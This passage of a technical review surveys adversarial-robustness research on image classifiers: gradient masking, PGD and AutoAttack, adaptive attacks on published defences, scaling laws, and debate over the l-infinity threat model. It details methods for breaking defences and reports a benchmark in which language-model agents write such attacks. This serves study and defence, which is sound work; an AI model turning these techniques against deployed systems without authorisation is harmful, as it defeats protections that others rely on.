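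*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and compares many CIFAR-10 networks on tests for it. One was trained by adversarial interpolation, which perturbs the labels as well as the images. Its accuracy was 73.5% under PGD at ε = 8/255, 70.0% at 16/255, and 4% under an attack with no limit on the perturbation. A network trained on PGD examples scored 29.5%, 8.0% and zero under the same three attacks. AutoAttack, a stronger test described below, gave 39% for the first network and 27.5% for the second at 8/255, so PGD had overstated the first network's robustness by 34.5 points and the second's by 2. A black-box attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs left the first network at 73%, so comparing PGD with that attack alone would not have revealed this overstatement.

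### Too few steps against logit pairing

PGD can also fail with a perfectly ordinary gradient if its user stops too early. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. The method pushes a network to give an image and its attacked version similar logits:

minimise over θ: average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ·D(f(x), f(x + δ*)) ],

where δ* is the perturbation that the training attack found, D measures the distance between two lists of logits, and λ sets the weight on that distance. They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

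In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the released evaluation code on a released network with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. The loss around an image was often bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the search needed more steps to reach the same result. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

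*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) also tested two less compute-intensive methods from the same work. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The first attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, the usual setting, and the others take 200 steps of about 0.2.

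| Training method | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two methods that need little compute made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Adversarial logit pairing gave real robustness on MNIST, about as much as PGD training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the method's inventors had released a network whose accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when the attack was made stronger. Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying many step sizes, step counts and restarts before trusting a PGD result.

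### A loss with no slope

More steps and restarts don't help PGD when the loss gives it no gradient. Suppose a network has logits (3, 1, 0) for an image of the first class. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, which PGD can use.

Multiplying the network's last layer by 100 changes the logits to (300, 100, 0). The predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but the probability of the second class is now e^−200, or about 10^−87. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. All three slopes become zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD stays at its starting point.

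Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Nearly all entries of its input gradient were zero, and a 100-step PGD attack was almost ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

An attacker could instead maximise the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one, known as the margin loss. Its slope doesn't vanish when the network is confident, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference of logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

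DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For (3, 1, 0) it is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −2/3. For (300, 100, 0) it is −200/300, again −2/3. Since the two networks have the same DLR loss at every image, they also have the same input gradient. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong, so raising it also aims more directly at an error than raising cross-entropy does.

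### When one logit dominates

PGD can move an input in the wrong direction when it maximizes the margin loss, which is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one. Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the strongest wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss then rises at a rate of 2, so PGD raises the pixel. But the only adversarial example may require lowering the pixel, which raises the wrong logit slowly at first and later makes it overtake the correct one. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would lower the pixel.

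Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, used this idea to build an attack. It spends its first 20 steps on one of the two logits and its remaining 80 on the margin, switching logits at each restart. It lowered the accuracy of six of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by more than two percentage points beyond the best of four other attacks. The accuracy of the network trained with adversarial interpolation fell from 73.1% under PGD to 45.1% under the new attack.

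Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to leave some probability on the wrong classes. In an ordinary network, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 10.9%, but accuracy under the new attack was still zero. In a PGD-trained network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, while accuracy under the new attack hardly changed, from 44.7% to 44.5%.

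### Choosing the step size automatically

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size with an adaptive one. In their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and is reduced when progress slows.

For a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

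- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. The long early stretches let the attack explore the box, and the shorter later ones let it settle near a maximum. In the earlier one-input example with loss 6a − a², steps of size 2 bounced between a = 2 and a = 4 without raising the loss. Leaving momentum aside, APGD would halve the step to 1 and move from a = 2 to the peak at a = 3.

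Momentum carries part of the previous move into the next one. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from xₖ, then APGD moves to

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

where Π clips the result to the box. With cross-entropy, APGD left a lower accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a fixed step of 2ε did best. The average gain was small, though: the strongest single PGD version left 54.8% and APGD 54.0%. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step rule.

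### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two older attacks. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance.

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
- Targeted APGD uses a form of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class, and makes a run for each of the nine most likely ones.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, again for nine classes.
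- Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

They ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most from recent conference papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. For 13 networks, the drop was more than ten points. The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031, including the one by Atzmon and colleagues and two published in 2020 by groups led by Xiao and Pang.

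| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

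The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, in the first row, fell from 47.04% to 44.04% accuracy. This modest loss fits their conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD. The lower rows show why AutoAttack needs several parts. Cross-entropy was nearly useless against Pang's network, FAB had no effect on Xiao's, and Square Attack, the weakest part on the first two networks, did best on Xiao's. Several defences reported to have record robustness turned out to be weaker than plain PGD training.

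### A fixed test or a new attack each time

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could evaluate their defences poorly, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning. A fixed test such as AutoAttack also lets researchers compare defences, because they can't choose weak settings for their own. But Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

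The other approach is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after seeing the finished defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defence.

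AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, is hard to improve on for an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its attacks with their own more specialised ones, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on any of their 17 networks, though this doesn't prove that the remaining images are safe.

Adaptive attacks matter most when a defence adds rounding, randomness or another processing stage, because a fixed attack may then follow a useless gradient. Croce and Hein had to adapt their own AutoAttack for randomised classifiers by averaging 20 gradients at every step and leaving out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the boundary that a little randomness can undo them. Under the modified attack, one randomised network's accuracy was 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%. A defence can therefore pass the standard AutoAttack because the attack is unsuited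 to that kind of defence. In 2022 Croce and other researchers broke nine more defences, all of which adapt the input or the network at test time.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the cycle of new defences and new attacks continues. Adversarial training has survived so far, but it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

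### AI agents that write attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and added 24 rewritten as clear, simple exercises. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return perturbed versions within a fixed budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

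General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Apart from problems with messy code, most failures came from the masking described above. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of the input pixels, whose gradient didn't help the attack. It never fixed gradients that existed but were misleading.

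No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the models kept calling functions it doesn't have. The same agent broke 13 of the 24 exercises.

In the published version, Carlini and colleagues report that their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. This weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, at least for defences with familiar flaws. The models might have seen published breaks of some defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are probably lower than what agents could achieve by the end of 2026.

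### Does reinforcement-learning training stop PGD?

In June 2026, Zou, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training image classifiers with reinforcement learning raised their accuracy under PGD. The network treats an image as a state and a label as an action. It draws a label, half the time completely at random, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, fourteen times the usual 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.0% with ordinary training to 55.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points.

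Most of this gain comes from gradient masking. The table compares the two networks with versions that were also adversarially trained, using FGSM examples and the TRADES loss. In the transfer test, Zou and colleagues computed the perturbations on a normally trained network.

| Training | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | Square | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
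| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 5.0% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 9.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 48.6% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

Under PGD, the network trained by reinforcement learning kept 55.8% accuracy, but perturbations computed on another network reduced it to 8.3%. Harmful perturbations therefore existed for most images, and PGD had failed to find them. APGD and Square Attack also removed nearly all of the network's apparent advantage. The gradients were consistent with this explanation. During the attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the network trained by reinforcement learning, so PGD kept partly reversing its steps.

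Zou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples remain, but see a practical benefit in making them harder to find. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, saying that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The combination with adversarial training looks more promising because its lead persists under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But PGD also greatly overstated its robustness, because perturbations computed on the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy from 48.6% to 22.6%. Reinforcement learning also ran for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for ordinary training, which may explain part of the lead. Zou and colleagues leave an attack designed for these networks to future work.

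## How much robustness was gained, and whether the ℓ∞ ball is the right test

The best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 75.28% in 2024. Bunzel found no network newer than 2024 on the RobustBench ranking in July 2026, so 75.28% was still the record there.

| Year | Main change | AutoAttack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | PGD training | 44.0% |
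| 2019 | TRADES | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 500 million training images | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer | 75.0% |

For the 59.5% network, Carmon and colleagues added half a million unlabelled photographs to the training data and used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels. Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images in 2023, and Peng and colleagues then gained 0.4 points by changing the network's design. The 73.7% network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network in the last row, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), is not among the 98 that Bunzel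 compared.

### How secure is the record?

MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. It records the mean of each internal feature and replaces any value close to the mean with the mean. If a feature has a mean of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, a value of 0.55 becomes 0.5, while 0.7 stays as it is. This tends to remove small changes caused by an attacker. MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08% on the network of Peng and colleagues. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 points.

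MeanSparse has zero gradient wherever it substitutes the mean, as did the rounding defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but this offers only limited protection against overestimating robustness. An independent attack that ignores the substitution when computing gradients would be a better test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 robust networks with a wider set of methods, but MeanSparse was not one of them. Without such a test, 73.71% is the safer figure.

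*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports an even higher figure, 76.4%. Wang replaced the last layer of the Bartoldson network with one that chooses the class whose typical point is nearest to the image's features. These points depend partly on the labels that the old last layer gives to the whole batch, so a tiny change can make them jump. Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradient, and therefore runs APGD on two smoother stand-ins for the network and Square Attack on the network itself.

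Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%, and the unmodified network scored 74.1% in the same evaluation. The result is not comparable with the RobustBench record, because Wang used only about a quarter of the test images and attacks on substitute networks can miss perturbations that fool only the full network.

### Data, size and architecture

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data directly by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them. The synthetic images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps.

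| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points. The diffusion model that generated them was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the improvement required no new photographs. With 50 million images, the network rarely trains on the same one twice, so it is much less prone to the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

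Larger networks and longer training helped too. The smaller of two transformers reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

Architecture mattered less. After 2,000 epochs the smaller transformer was only 0.6 points ahead of the 2023 WideResNet, a wide residual network of the kind Mądry and colleagues used, though the transformer had only a third as many weights. The transformer also needed a different optimiser, Lion, which gave it a clean accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 75.1% under standard gradient descent. Lion barely changed a WideResNet's results, so the optimiser does not explain the transformer's lead.

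New training methods have added little on their own since 2020. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several of them on the same small network. On CIFAR-10, AWP (2020) reached 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while RPAT (2025) reached 82.3% and 50.8%. Most of the progress since TRADES therefore came from more data and the larger training runs that the data made worthwhile.

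### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives average accuracies and the robust networks' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Behind best ordinary network | Behind same architecture |
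| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. This gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have better architectures too. The column covers only the 90 robust networks for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for the same architecture.

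The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. The robust networks therefore make almost 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network has 75.1% clean accuracy and only 44.8% robust accuracy.

The transformer of Wu and colleagues does better than this average. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than that of any of Bunzel's 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and its robust accuracy is only 0.3 points below the record.

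### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy can be inherent in the data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other inputs equals ηy plus noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, each of the 900 inputs is only weakly correlated with the label, but their average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.033, so a classifier that uses the average's sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift each of these inputs by 0.2 against the label, which changes the mean to −0.1y and makes this classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

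Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If ε is at least 2η and a classifier has a clean error rate of e, then

robust accuracy ≤ e·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

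The theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that it exists for photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images from different classes. The closest pair were about 0.21 apart, and the boxes around two images overlap only if the images are within 2 × 8/255, or about 0.063, of each other. Some function therefore labels every image in the dataset, and everything in its box, correctly. The measurement does not establish whether training can find such a function that also works on new images.

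Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness causes part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. It requires the same prediction throughout the ℓ∞ ball, even where the true label probabilities change slightly from point to point. They proposed a definition that allows the prediction to change with those probabilities.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that much of the loss seen in practice comes from limited data and poor settings. Synthetic images raised clean and robust accuracy together. In another test, they lowered β, the weight TRADES puts on stability, from 6 to 2. Clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.2%, and AutoAttack accuracy rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.2%. But no robust network has reached 99.5% clean accuracy, so these results do not rule out a smaller conflict between clean and robust accuracy that would remain with unlimited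 data.

### Predictive but fragile features

The 900 weak inputs in the example are useful to an ordinary classifier and dangerous to a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), proposed that photographs contain many patterns of this kind. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

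average of y·f(x) > 0,

and it is robustly useful if

average of [ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0,

where S is the perturbation set. In the example above, x₁ has an average of 0.9 without an attack and 0.7 with one, so it is robustly useful. Each weak input has an average of 0.1 without an attack and −0.1 with one, so it is useful but fragile.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose another class at random and used a targeted attack with a small ℓ2 budget to change the picture until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They stored the changed picture with the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set was right on about 63% of normal, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

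In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so dogs were always given the same wrong label. The visible content of the training pictures then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new network still labelled about 44% of normal test pictures correctly. It could have learned this only from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that help predict the class of real photographs.

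According to this account, attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same data, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it trains a network to ignore patterns that would help on unaltered images. But the account does not cover every adversarial example. In a published reply, Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images.

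### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far the CIFAR-10 record could rise with more data and larger networks. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Seven versions of the image generators produced data of different quality, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 1.65 for the best to 35.54 for the worst. The FID is zero if the synthetic images match real ones statistically. The team trained all the networks with TRADES and ten PGD steps, using nearly every image only once.

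The team then fitted formulas that predict the TRADES loss on test images from the number of weights, N, and the number of training images, D. The main one has the form

L(N, D) = A/N^p + B/D^q + E,

where A, B, E, p and q are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks with more data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on the FID. The fitted E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

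A second relation gives the computation needed for training, about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations for these networks. Each image takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Together, the two relations determine the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Both should increase at nearly the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large.

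By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of data it saw. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network. This is good evidence for the formulas, because they predicted a better configuration before anyone had tried it. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. The largest run, a WideResNet with 94 layers trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

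The same formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% network. That many operations would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The plateau is much less certain than the advice on network size, because it rests on extrapolating over about nine powers of ten and nobody can observe E directly. The team tried a second formula that treated data quality differently and got a similar E of 0.52, but both formulas have the same basic shape and were fitted to the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer on about 500 million images, counting repeats, and it scored 1.3 points higher than the WideResNet did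 with the same number. Another architecture or training method could therefore follow a different curve. For the method Bartoldson and colleagues studied, though, more computation alone is clearly not a practical route to 90%.

### Do the attacked images still fit their labels?

A limit below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. The network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack mislabelled the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the attacked versions, and the three people also labelled the originals.

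On average, the people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that people mislabel almost a tenth of attacked images comes from this figure, which is close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 labelled about 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the whole set under the same assumption.

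Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the images they considered invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

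These figures overstate the effect of the attack somewhat. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must also have mislabelled at least a tenth of the originals. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also acknowledge that three raters from the team that ran the study are a very small sample.

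Still, the study found a problem with the test. If a picture in the box around a horse looks like a deer, a classifier that calls it a deer is correct, but AutoAttack counts that answer as an error. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured don't rule this out, because they show only that no deer and horse images in the dataset are close together. An attack can create a deer-like picture that is not in the dataset.

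The problem also grows as networks improve. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with faint patterns that people don't notice. A robust network ignores most of these, so the attack has to make changes that people notice too. Tramèr and others had already shown in 2020 that the much larger budgets common on MNIST allow one digit to be turned into another without leaving the box. A network that keeps the original label throughout the box then meets the definition of robustness, even though any person would say it mislabels the new digit.

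### Attackers who don't need small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that few real attackers have reason to stay inside the ℓ∞ ball, the box of allowed perturbations. They looked for practical situations in which an attacker receives a particular image and must return one that looks the same, and found no convincing case.

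Real attackers usually have more freedom than the ℓ∞ ball allows. A spammer can write any message that still sells the product. Someone who uploads a forbidden image can crop it, add a border or change its colours, as long as it still gives viewers what they want. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. A defence against pixel changes of up to 8/255 does little to stop any of these attackers.

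Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who can choose among many natural images may need no perturbation at all. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy still gets one image in a hundred wrong, and the attacker can look for one of those. A defence that lowers clean accuracy to gain robustness inside the ball may therefore make the attacker's job easier. They objected to papers that presented work on small perturbations as a solution to a security problem, but not to studying such perturbations to learn how networks generalise.

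### Other kinds of change and other budgets

Robustness in the ℓ∞ ball often does not extend to other changes that look just as harmless. If a picture contains a sharp edge between black and white, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1. This makes the ℓ∞ distance as large as possible, although the two pictures look almost identical.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, summarises a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against 180 attacks. The attacks fall into nine families, including colour changes, spatial distortions and norm-bounded perturbations. Many defences did well on average but worse than random guessing in the worst case.

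A network trained for robustness in one norm can also fail under attacks bounded in another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that can change only a few pixels but can change each of them by any amount. A CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ2 robustness kept less than 10% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks when it could change 20 of the image's 1,024 pixels. A network trained against such sparse attacks kept more than 30%.

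Even within one norm, testing at a single budget gives an incomplete picture. Suppose one network has a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while another has 55% and 30%. The usual ranking puts the first network ahead, though the second loses accuracy more slowly. Scionis and colleagues therefore returned to the older search for the smallest harmful change, which covers every budget at once. They rank networks by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which equals the average size of the smallest harmful changes their attacks find. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network whose size for each image is the largest found on any tested network. For example, if the sizes for three images are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 on one network and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04 on another, both networks average 0.04. The imaginary network has 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06, which average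 0.05, so both networks score 0.8.

The networks' ranking depended considerably on the choice of budget. When the budget changed, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞. But Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the usual budget, so the standard test probably identifies the better of two networks in most cases.

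The area gives robustness at very large budgets as much weight as at small ones, even though many perturbed images no longer fit their labels at large budgets. The score also depends on which other networks are in the comparison.

### The case for keeping the ball

The ball's main advantage is its precise definition. A program can instantly check whether a perturbation is allowed, and two laboratories that test the same network are solving the same problem. Broader goals, such as resistance to every change that a person would consider harmless, have no such definition. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks should produce only images that still fit their labels, but they needed three people and a language model to judge a few thousand small images.

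Precise budgets also make mistakes visible, and other researchers discovered the broken defences of 2018 to 2020 by finding perturbations within the budgets their inventors had stated. The attacks are now also well matched to the problem. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with the best result from their collection of attacks, on a scale where 100% means that no attack in the collection did better at any budget. For ℓ∞ attacks on the eight CIFAR-10 networks they had set aside for testing, AutoAttack scored between 99.0% and 99.7%. Its scores for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were mostly lower.

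Defenders of the ℓ∞ ball also treat robustness within it as a minimum requirement. A network that withstands small changes to each pixel may still fail when someone rotates the image or covers part of it, but a network that fails under small changes is not robust. This argument works only if the changes leave the correct label the same. At 8/255 they do for most images, and ordinary networks fail at much smaller budgets. The altered pictures that AlexNet labelled "ostrich", for example, still showed their original subjects.

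The same test also works on newer models, such as vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them and usually rely on a separate network to process the image. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues attacked such models with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, which was enough to ruin their descriptions of ordinary photographs. Adversarially training the image network restored much of the lost performance without retraining the language model. Attacks with budgets this small are also less likely to change what the picture shows.

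The objections therefore affect high scores more than low ones. A network whose accuracy falls to 5% inside a small ℓ∞ ball has a serious fault, whatever real attackers might do. But if two networks score 73.7% and 75.3% at 8/255, some of their errors are on images that people would mislabel too, and the scores don't measure how well either network would handle a sticker, a crop or a change in lighting.

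## The first attacks on reinforcement-learning agents, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 several groups applied the gradient attacks used on image classifiers to agents trained to play video games. These agents used convolutional networks much like those of the classifiers, so an attacker could keep most of the method and replace only the parts that depend on a label.

### From labels to actions

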